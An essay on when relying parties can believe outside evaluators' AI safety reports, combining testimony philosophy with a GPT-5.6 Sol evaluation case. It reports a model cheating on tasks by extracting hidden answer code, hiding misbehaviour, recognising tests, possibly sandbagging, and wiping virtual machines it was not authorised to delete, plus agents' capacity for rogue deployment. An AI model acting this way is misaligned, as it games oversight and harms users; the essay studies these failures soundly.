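# When to believe an outside evaluator's report that an AI system is safe

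## What is an outside evaluator telling us about an AI system?

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public claims about how dangerous those systems are, and several of the largest now let outside bodies examine the claims. The company is the *developer*, and the outside body that tests the systems or reviews the safety claims is the *evaluator*. When the evaluator publishes its results, it often makes an *attestation*, which is a statement intended for others to rely on that a system or company has some property, such as being safe for a given use. A *relying party* is anyone who must decide whether to act on that statement, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer, a regulator or a citizen deciding how worried to be.

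In July 2026, for example, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a long document on the risks of its newest models that summarizes tests by several outside evaluators. Few readers could repeat those tests, because the evaluators worked on the models before release and some read the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers and that ordinary users do not see. A relying party can decide how much weight to give the evaluators' findings, but can seldom check them.

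### The evaluators

METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own and has recently begun to assess risks inside AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. Apollo Research tests for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Other evaluators specialise in a single field, such as SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, and the security firm Irregular, which tests for hacking ability.

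None of these bodies certifies AI systems as safe. Certification requires a standard, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that frontier capability tests have no technical standards yet, which makes even comparing two assessors' results difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because developers do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Better access does not solve this problem. Anthropic began giving METR's staff employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They may learn a great deal from that access, but they still have no agreed standard for judging what they learn.

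### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any statement, spoken or written, that someone may believe on another person's word. Courtroom testimony is a small part of this. Testimony is how people know their own date of birth, the boiling point of nitrogen, and most of what happened before they were born.

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about brakes wants to buy a used car. She asks a mechanic to look, and he writes back that the brakes are sound. She now has some *justification* for believing it, meaning a good reason to believe it. Her belief could still be false if the mechanic was careful but missed a hidden flaw. If she had instead believed a passing stranger who was only joking, she might have been right by luck, without any justification. Relying parties are in her position when they read a report about an AI system. They cannot yet know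 how things will turn out, so they must ask what justifies believing the report today.

Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The buyer might start with a credence of 0.7 that the brakes are sound, since most cars on sale have working brakes, and move to 0.95 after reading the mechanic's note.

She may then learn something that removes or weakens her justification, which is called a *defeater*. A friend might tell her that the car's brake pedal went to the floor on a drive yesterday. This is a *rebutting* defeater because it suggests that the claim is false, and it should push her credence well below 0.7. Or she might find out that the mechanic never took the wheels off. This is an *undercutting* defeater because it removes her reason to rely on the mechanic's note without suggesting that the brakes are bad. It should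 only return her credence to roughly where it stood before the note arrived. A defeater can itself be defeated, for instance if the friend turns out to have driven a different car.

Evidence can rebut an evaluator's judgement about an AI system or undercut it. If a model in public use does what the evaluator judged it unlikely to do, that rebuts the judgement. The judgement is undercut if the model behaved well during the test because it recognised the test, since its good behaviour then no longer supports a conclusion about ordinary use. OpenAI reports a mild case of undercutting in the GPT-5.6 system card. The UK institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed instance of unprompted sabotage. But Sol showed some awareness of being evaluated in 3.2% of those runs, and in 9% of runs in a second test, where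 sabotage was already under way when the model took over. The institute therefore asked readers to treat its low sabotage rates with caution.

### Four claims that pass for "it is safe"

Evaluators make claims of very different strength, and a busy reader may hear all of them as "it is safe".

The narrowest claim is a measurement of what happened in a test. The UK institute ran Sol through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had completed it in 2. The institute added that its simulated networks are smaller and simpler than real ones.

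Even a measurement can depend on a decision the evaluator makes. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust.

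A second kind of claim is a finding of compliance, a judgment about whether a system has crossed a threshold set by a policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for an AI system's ability to improve AI systems, and METR judged that Sol falls short of it. How reassuring such a finding is depends on where the threshold is set. A lax policy is easy to satisfy, and a system may cross a cautious policy's threshold long before it is dangerous. In the executive summary of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR made two judgments that would each be misleading alone. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in question had been low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

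"The risk is low" is a judgement, and a larger claim than the first two. Whoever makes it has to decide which harms matter, how they would come about and whether the available tests bear on them. The judgement also applies only to a limited period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a single month. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months, so the reassuring half of this finding would be out of date by the end of 2026.

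The evaluators do not make the last claim, that a system is safe for every user and purpose, with no time limit. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early account of Apollo Research's mission, lists false confidence among the risks of audits and warns that behavioural tests do not guarantee safety. METR wrote that nobody should take its Sol evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public can rely, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It attached a similar warning to the *Frontier Risk Report*, whose participants could have withdrawn partway through without anyone outside knowing. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, but it offers them as testimony for readers to weigh like any other, not as an assurance.

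### Apollo Research on GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo Research's assessment of Sol shows how much the wording of an attestation matters. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and some pre-release versions. To test for *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do, Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly. Its accuracy did not drop. Apollo also found that Sol remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether its aims match its developer's) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate is welcome only if Sol notices tests less often. It may instead notice them just as often but mention them less in its reasoning.

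In *A Science of Scheming*, a page listing its past evaluations, Apollo Research says it found no evidence that Sol poses "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines".

That sentence is carefully limited. Finding no evidence is informative only to the extent that the search was likely to find it if it existed. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors that reviewers catch in developers' safety arguments, and readers of evaluations can make it just as easily. "Substantially higher" also does not rule out somewhat higher. And because the claim is a comparison, how reassuring it is depends on the models used for comparison. One of these was GPT-5.3-Codex. When Apollo tested it in February 2026, it scored almost perfectly on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research and outdid the human baselines,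 so a system no worse than that one can still deserve a close watch.

Apollo has sometimes made stronger claims. In December 2025 it wrote that GPT-5.2 was "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming", which is a claim about what the model can do, not how it compares with another model. The published finding on Sol contains no such claim, and the one about GPT-5.2 does not justify the same conclusion about Sol, a newer model. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the lack of an adverse finding does not mean that model passed.

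Apollo's evaluation left out much of what someone relying on it might care about. OpenAI's monitoring showed that Sol, more often than GPT-5.5, took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though still at low rates. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking and wiped them, possibly along with unsaved work. This does not contradict Apollo's finding, which was about catastrophic scheming and not about whether the model was safe in general.

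People who read only the system card learn about the evaluators' findings through OpenAI's summaries. METR published its own report, so readers can compare the two versions. OpenAI's summary includes METR's doubts about the time-horizon figure and its judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but leaves out METR's warning against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

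### Facts, and what an evaluator makes of them

METR's report on Sol mixes two activities that Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people should keep apart. One is *fact generation*, which means running a test or trying to break into a system, and recording the result. The other is *evidence analysis*, which means working out how much risk the facts imply, whoever produced them. Shlegeris classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK institute as fact generation, and METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* does both. He finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing don't separate the two activities, since they seem to need different skills. He also suspects that during the main period of risk outsiders should generate only a fairly small part of the relevant facts,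 and that companies should report the rest.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods to a model, from methodology reviews. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

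A reader who accepts a generated fact is trusting the evaluator to be honest and to have run the test properly on the right model. If an evaluator reports 7 successes in 10 attempts and there were 4, someone lied or made a mistake, and a second team with the same access could probably expose it. A reader who accepts an evidence analysis is trusting the analyst's judgement in thinking of the right dangers, weighing each fact properly and noticing what was missing. Two honest and competent people can disagree about all of this, and repeating the experiment won't settle it. However, an analyst who lays out both the evidence and the argument needs less trust than an experimenter does, because readers can follow the reasoning and reject a step. They lose that check when the developer withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment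 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Errors in the facts an analyst uses also carry over into the analyst's conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could catch bad inferences in the report but had no independent way to catch false statements about what goes on inside Anthropic, so anyone who relies on their review is also relying on Anthropic.

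The Sol evaluation has the same dependence, though less obviously. METR said that its own measurement had failed. It still judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who accepts that judgement is relying on OpenAI's scores and METR's sense of the trend, and hardly at all on the tests that METR ran.

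METR had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR called this a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because a company that had detected and reported these fairly overt faults would probably detect worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on worse faults being about as visible as the milder ones, which would not be true of a model that schemed well. Readers can assess this inference for themselves, and they can believe every fact METR reports about Sol's conduct without being reassured.

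## What could justify taking an evaluator's word at all?

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains one plainly reassuring judgement, that the model falls short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for the ability to improve AI systems. Suppose a civil servant has to use the report to tell a minister whether the new model calls for emergency measures. She has met nobody from METR and could not repeat its work. She knows that METR made the judgement, but the minister wants to know whether it is true.

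In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes two ways a hearer could be justified in believing what a speaker says. The hearer may infer that it is true from what she has found out about the speaker, reasoning as she would on any other subject. Or she may have a special right to trust speakers without evidence. *Non-reductionists* hold that hearers have this right. *Reductionists* hold that only the inference can justify belief, and so they reduce testimony to a mixture of perception, memory and inference.

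### Believing on evidence

Reductionists usually trace their view to David Hume. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reproduced by Hume Texts Online), he wrote that our confidence in testimony comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and from seeing that the facts usually match what witnesses report. He treated a witness's word like any other sign. People expect fire where they see smoke because they have found the two together, and they believe witnesses for the same sort of reason. Hume still valued testimony, and Axel Gelfert, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), recalls his remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony.

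The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates the modern condition in two parts. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater, which is information against the claim or its source that she cannot answer.

*Global* reductionists look for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The civil servant would reason that METR says Sol falls short of the threshold, that most of what people say is true, and that Sol therefore probably does fall short. The best-known objections come from C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992). To find out whether people generally tell the truth, she would have to check what Alice told her, and for most claims that means asking Bill. She then needs to know whether Bill tells the truth, so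 she asks Carly. Either the chain never ends or it comes back to Alice. She could check claims herself instead, but nobody has personally confirmed enough history, medicine and biology to support a generalisation about what people say on those subjects.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suspects that people have more evidence than Coady allows. A small child hears an adult talk about the furry cat, sees the cat, and sees that the adult is looking at it too. A few years of this might give the child good evidence that people mostly talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press the suggestion, and it would not help the civil servant much, because she cannot see METR's test runs or the scores that OpenAI passed to METR.

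Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless, but she thinks it is unnecessary. People are nearly always right about what they had for breakfast and often wrong about harder matters, so the average reliability of everything people say is a poor guide to whether one statement is true. A *local* reductionist asks only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent about a claim when it would be true if she sincerely asserted it on that occasion. The definition is deliberately worded this way because competence has to be a fact about the speaker. The civil servant needs to know more than that either METR did not make the claim or the claim is true. If she already knew that Sol falls short of the threshold, she would know that much without knowing anything about METR, and METR's word would add nothing.

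For Fricker, a hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere, as long as the hearer stays alert for signs of duplicity and finds none. The hearer may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as a person's name or place of work. On subjects where people often go wrong, the hearer cannot assume competence and needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. The capabilities of a new AI model are surely one of these subjects. The civil servant may therefore begin by assuming that METR means what it wrote, but not that METR is right.

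Fricker relies a good deal on a speaker's tone and manner to reveal duplicity, because few people lie expertly. Some critics cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at spotting false testimony, and others dispute that evidence. The dispute hardly matters for a written report, since the reader cannot observe the writer's manner.

Fricker's preferred method suits documents better. The hearer tries to explain why the speaker made a claim, and Fricker ranks a good explanation above a record of past accuracy. METR admitted that it had failed to measure Sol's time horizon reliably, and it told readers that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. An organisation trying to flatter OpenAI would be unlikely to publish either statement, so honest judgement looks like the better explanation of the reassuring sentence too. This is much stronger evidence of METR's sincerity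 than of its competence, because an evaluator can be candid about a failed measurement and still draw the wrong conclusion from other evidence.

It is unclear how strictly to take the ban on reasons that rest on testimony. Nearly everything the civil servant knows about METR comes from things she has read, and METR itself is the source for the claim that it takes no payment. If none of her reasons may rest on testimony, she has almost none left. Fricker is less strict. She wants reasons that do not depend on the word of the speaker in question, and she thinks it a mistake to try to justify all of one's testimony-based beliefs at once, because testimony helped to form the whole outlook from which anyone judges a speaker. On her version, a journalist's account of METR's finances can count, but METR's own account needs support from elsewhere. A reductionist could believe evaluators only under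 a milder requirement like this one.

Two standard counterexamples remain. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without checking their parents' record, and Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement. A traveller in a strange city also seems justified in believing the first person who tells her where her hotel is, though she knows next to nothing about that person. Tim Kenyon has replied for the reductionists that the context of a conversation supplies more information than it seems to. Local people tend to know the streets and seldom gain by misdirecting visitors. Neither assumption carries over to a judgement about a frontier model, so the traveller's case is a poor guide to METR's.

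### Believing by right

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, stated the classic version of the rival view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). Reid thought that people rely on one another's word much as they rely on their eyes, without first proving that either is reliable. He held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker deserves no trust. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, he also thought that the tendency to believe is unlimited in children and that people learn to resist it as they grow up.

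Coady belongs to this camp, as does Tyler Burge, whose Acceptance Principle (1993) is the version philosophers now discuss most. Under this principle, a hearer may accept a statement that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks the principle needs no support from experience. His argument is roughly that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that reason is on the whole a guide to truth. Peter Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, grants the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that Burge can derive it from the nature of reason.

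The civil servant is in a much better position on this view. She understands METR's sentence and METR presented it as true, so she starts out with justification for believing it, even if she knows nothing about METR.

A hearer can keep Burge's right to believe what she is told even when a speaker lies or is mistaken. As Graham reconstructs the theory, she has the right when her capacity for understanding and believing people is working properly and is reliable in *normal conditions*. These are the conditions in which the capacity formed, both when language evolved and when she learned to talk. A steady stream of lies would take her out of normal conditions, but she would still keep the right as long as she had no reason to suspect the lies. If every AI evaluator were badly wrong, readers with no reason to suspect it would still be entitled to believe them all, so the right gives little assurance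 that a report is true.

An evaluator's report may also fall outside the normal conditions in which people learned to trust one another, since those did not include reading assessments of software whose maker could veto parts of the text. METR's own warning gives the civil servant some reason to think she is outside those conditions.

The standard complaint against non-reductionists is that their view permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the story and none to believe it, and believing it seems irrational. Fricker calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that everyone knows false statements are common on some subjects, and that when many statements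 of one kind are false, it is bad reasoning to assume the next is true merely because it is of that kind. Anyone can put up a website, call it an AI safety institute and post findings. On the non-reductionist view, a reader who had never heard of it or of METR would have the same initial right to believe either.

Speakers may also have good reason to lie. Batoon's *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* answers this "rational deception" objection by arguing that it is never rational to assert a lie, an unusual position with roots in Kant. Even if this argument succeeds completely, an evaluator could still be honestly mistaken, which is the more likely fault in METR's judgement about Sol.

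### Something from the speaker, something from the hearer

On Lackey's own theory, in *Learning from Words* (2008), the hearer needs positive reasons, but only ones good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must also in fact be a reliable reporter, whether or not the hearer can tell. The finder of the notebook doesn't meet the hearer's condition, while the traveller meets it on thin evidence because her reasons no longer have to justify the belief on their own.

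Sanford Goldberg describes two cases that suggest why it should matter what the speaker knows. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case Fred knows this, and in the second he makes it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma's reasons for believing him are the same in both cases, yet she seems to know where Barney was only if Fred did.

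Something similar could happen to the civil servant. METR's staff could have examined OpenAI's benchmark scores carefully before relying on them, or they could have copied them out against a deadline. If Lackey is right, the civil servant's justification depends partly on which of these happened, but she cannot tell from the report because it would read the same either way.

David James Barnett raises a problem for theories that make justification depend on the speaker's actual reliability. Rebecca reports that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar reports that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the driver who hears them cannot tell which is which. It sounds wrong to say that she has justification for believing Rebecca and none for believing Umar. The problem is serious if a relying party wants advice, because nobody can follow an instruction to believe only reliable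 evaluators without a way to identify them. Lackey's theory is more useful for locating faults. The civil servant might do everything a careful reader should and still believe a worthless report, in which case avoiding the mistake would have required a better evaluation rather than more careful reading.

### What does an evaluator vouch for?

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think all these theories miss what people do when they tell each other things. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that whoever left it was there, whether or not they meant to leave it. Besides giving you evidence, a friend who tells you the shop is open invites you to trust her and takes responsibility for its being true. According to the *assurance view*, her vouching is at least part of your justification for believing her, and it differs in kind from evidence because nobody can vouch by accident.

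According to Hinchman (2005), a speaker who tells a hearer something intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to gain the reason directly by recognising it. The speaker has told the hearer something only if the hearer recognises all of this.

His definition helps distinguish between ways an organisation may hedge its reports. A testing firm that disclaims all liability for errors has limited what it will pay if it is wrong, but it still presents its findings as true and means readers to believe them. Similarly, a passer-by who says "the station is that way, but don't blame me" has still told you where the station is. But if the firm states that only its client may rely on the report, it withdraws the invitation from everyone else. Even if it posts the report online, it has not told the public anything in Hinchman's sense, and they can only treat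 the document as evidence, like the fingerprint.

METR warned that its Sol evaluation was not formal oversight. It vouched for its own judgement, but because OpenAI could block some conclusions, it declined to vouch that bad news would have been made public. A minister would probably want that second assurance most, and METR could not give it.

Lackey uses the case of an eavesdropper to question whether vouching makes a belief any better. Your friend tells you that a shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is as good a judge of people. Your friend vouched for the claim only to you, but it is hard to see why that should make your belief better than hers. People who read about evaluations in a developer's system card are often in Evelyn's position, since they get the findings through the developer's summary.

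The objection seems right about belief. If the shop turns out to be shut, you can complain to your friend, but Evelyn cannot. A speaker who expects complaints has a motive to be careful, and a hearer may treat that motive as a reason to believe the speaker. But then the assurance is evidence of reliability, which any reductionist would accept. A firm that disclaims liability has still told its readers something, but the disclaimer weakens that evidence a little.

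### Whose judgement is it?

METR is an organisation, and its staff may disagree a good deal about what "METR judged". Philosophers have recently begun to ask what it takes for a group to testify. Deborah Tollefsen's example is the UN Population Commission, whose 47 members issued a report in 2002. Suppose some of its researchers had established that North America's population had risen, others that Central America's had stayed level, and others that South America's had fallen. Until the report appeared, no member believed the combined claim or had the evidence for it, yet the commission seems to have testified to it.

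John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, found the same thing in particle physics. He describes a 99-author paper on 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, which five groups then analysed separately. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

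Division of labour is fairly harmless when the pieces fit together, but disagreement is more awkward. Suppose an institute will call a model low-risk only if its tests were thorough and the model did nothing alarming in them, and three reviewers vote on each point. Ana accepts both. Ben thinks the tests were thorough but found one result alarming. Cleo saw nothing alarming but thinks the tests weren't thorough. Each point has a majority of two to one, so if the institute drafts its report point by point, it will conclude that the risk is low, even though Ben and Cleo both reject that conclusion.

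*Summativists* understand a group's testimony in terms of the testimony of some, most or all of its members. If they require most, the institute's report does not express the institute's testimony. *Non-summativists* think that a group can testify to something that none of its members asserts, so for them the institute has said that the risk is low, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it. Lackey thinks that depends on how reliable the group's statement is. She has argued elsewhere that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says. A creationist teacher who follows good textbooks can teach her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she thinks it false. Likewise, an institute with a good procedure for arriving at its reports might produce a reliable one whatever its staff believe. Paul Faulkner instead requires the group to have, or have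 access to, a body of justification for its claim. Whether the imaginary institute meets this condition depends on whether anyone can answer Ben and Cleo.

On either account, readers need to know how the institute chose its wording and whether anyone objected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes signed their review of part of Anthropic's risk report, so readers at least knew whose judgement it was.

### How blind is a layperson's trust?

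However METR's staff divide the work, they understand the subject and the civil servant does not. Hardwig builds his argument on this kind of inequality. A layperson has not done the expert's inquiry and is not competent to do it. She cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig maintains that her belief can still be rational if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. If it could not, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

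He draws from this the uncomfortable lesson that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not read a little about his illness and then diagnose himself. It is sensible for him to ask other doctors about his cardiologist, but he is still relying on experts. The patient may raise objections, and the experts will decide whether they are any good.

Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert may have a stake in the outcome, or may be lying, covering for colleagues or giving way to pressure. He notes that such charges matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. The civil servant cannot do that, so she has more reason than METR's peers to care who depends on whom.

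In a later paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust at least partially blind. Goldman objects that if a layperson's reliance is blind, it is hard to see how she could have any rational justification for it, and that Hardwig has slid into a sort of scepticism. Goldman distinguishes the expert's reasons for a claim (R) from a novice's reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons (R\*). A novice can have R\* with little or none of R. The civil servant cannot tell whether METR has read the trend in AI capabilities correctly, but she can see that METR identified the scores it relied on and who had supplied them, and that it set aside its own time-horizon figures because it did not trust them. These are reasons to think METR careful, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence from which a novice might build up more.

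Hardwig and Goldman agree more than this suggests. Hardwig already required good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, which is the same as R\*. They disagree about how well an outsider can tell an expert from a plausible impostor. Hardwig expected that asking the right questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman is more hopeful, though he does not claim that R\* is easy to get.

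Hardwig's argument also rests on a condition that AI evaluation may not always meet. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained inquiry, and an expert's view is more likely to be right where such inquiry is both necessary and effective. That condition seems to hold for testing whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a network. It is much less clear that it holds for forecasts of catastrophic risk, which have little record of success or failure and no agreed technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that even capability tests lack such standards. The civil servant would still be foolish to prefer her own guess about catastrophic risk to METR's judgement, but she gains less by deferring than a patient gains by deferring to a cardiologist.

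### How far do the theories agree?

Much of the debate between reductionists and non-reductionists concerns strangers the hearer knows nothing about. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets aside speakers whom the hearer regards as experts and speakers who work under professional or institutional demands for accuracy. METR arguably fits both descriptions, so someone relying on its reports might hope to avoid taking sides.

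Goldman offers a reason to think she can. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes shut, and someone nearby is describing the passing traffic. You may well have some justification for believing him, either by default or from experience. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold and facing the other way. On either theory, you no longer have that justification.

The civil servant knows that METR's judgement about Sol rested partly on scores from OpenAI, that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, and that OpenAI gains commercially from reassuring results. These facts bear on whether METR would have found out and said so if Sol were over the threshold, though they don't suggest that it is. That makes them a potential undercutting defeater. A non-reductionist who wants to keep believing METR has to answer it, presumably by pointing to METR's methods, its candour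 about what went wrong and its past conduct. A reductionist would have asked for the same things before believing METR.

So the theories nearly converge here, but only if a commercial interest or limited access counts as a defeater. Fricker distinguishes definite evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely raise the question. If only definite evidence can cancel the right to believe, the civil servant still has that right and doesn't have to justify her belief to anyone. If raising the question is enough, she loses the right to believe almost any evaluator that depends on a developer for access. Burge's phrase "stronger reasons" doesn't settle which standard applies.

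Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and David Henderson, require the hearer to stay alert for defeaters. Fricker had argued years earlier that a presumptive right (PR) with that duty attached "is not a PR at all", because the right was supposed to excuse the hearer from such work. She makes a concession of her own by treating sincerity as the default, and differs from these non-reductionists mainly on whether a hearer may presume competence on specialised subjects. That difference is small in theory, but a party relying on an evaluation of an AI system would notice it, because such evaluations deal almost entirely with specialised subjects.

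The theories also disagree about what can answer a defeater once everyone agrees there is one. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations. A non-reductionist may accept this on METR's word, provided the doubts about METR do not extend to what it says about its finances. Fricker would want confirmation from another source.

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree most about people who know very little about the source of a claim. Suppose someone hears on the radio that outside testers judged a new model incapable of automating AI research. She has never heard of METR or of OpenAI's right to block its conclusions. Non-reductionists would say that she is justified in believing the claim until somebody tells her about that arrangement. Reductionists would say that she was never justified, unless she had reasons to trust the station and the people it quoted. Non-reductionists can point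 out that people often lose a justification when they learn more, as the buyer did when she found out that her mechanic had never taken the wheels off. But the buyer at least had a reason to trust him at first, because she knew he was a mechanic.

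## How much must you check for yourself?

Suppose the civil servant decides to check METR's time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol herself. She would need the pre-release version of the model, METR's tasks, skilled people to time on those tasks, and engineers who can tell when a model has cheated. If she managed this, she would have her own measurement and no further use for METR's. Someone who checks every claim this way learns nothing from other people except what might be worth investigating.

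A reader who checks nothing saves effort, but she cannot tell METR from an impostor. Evaluators would also have less reason to be careful if no reader ever checked their reports.

A local reductionist, who wants reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, checks the speaker more than the claim. Some non-reductionists argue that hearers usually cannot get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy, and that they cannot need it, since people plainly do learn from testimony. Fricker denies that such confirmation is usually unavailable. Confirming that a speaker is trustworthy is often much easier than confirming what she says. The woman buying a used car cannot judge brake pads, but she can see from the dirt on the wheel nuts whether anyone has taken the wheels off. The civil servant can likewise find out which version of Sol METR tested and what OpenAI let METR see.

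### Watching for signs of trouble

Fricker also requires the hearer to *monitor* the speaker, which means being disposed to notice any signs of dishonesty or incompetence and to withhold belief if they appear. Monitoring doesn't require an investigation and can happen without conscious attention, just as a driver deep in conversation still brakes when a child steps into the road. Because it takes so little effort, Fricker can demand it of every hearer all the time.

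Requiring readers to judge an evaluator's honesty for themselves may not do any good, because people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled experiments in which nearly 25,000 people tried to tell lies from true statements without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

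Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber have used such findings to argue against reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if hearers cannot spot false testimony, monitoring speakers rarely gives them good reasons to believe anyone, and reductionists must conclude that people have far less justification for believing what they are told than they suppose. Michaelian argues that a hearer who monitors does about as well as one who trusts blindly. He accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need independent reasons, but denies that monitoring can supply them.

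Dan Sperber replied in 2013 that people catch falsehoods mainly by comparing them with what they already know and by remembering who has misled them before. Speakers expect this, so they are mostly honest. Paul Harris and colleagues have gathered evidence that even preschool children prefer to learn from people who have been right in the past. These replies seem fairly strong, because a typical experiment removes both of the checks Sperber describes. The subjects usually hear a short statement from a stranger they never meet again, on a topic they know little about.

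Reading a report is more like the situation Sperber describes. The civil servant cannot watch anyone's face, but she can compare the report with other information and come back to it later. She should also look for incompetence, which is more likely than lying and was not studied in the experiments on lying. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann lists warning signs that a layperson can recognise, such as past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, picking out favourable evidence and evading peer review. He adds that the absence of these signs does not show expertise, because plenty of honest and unbiased people know nothing about the subject.

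### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The list works nearly as well for a novice with a single evaluator's report.

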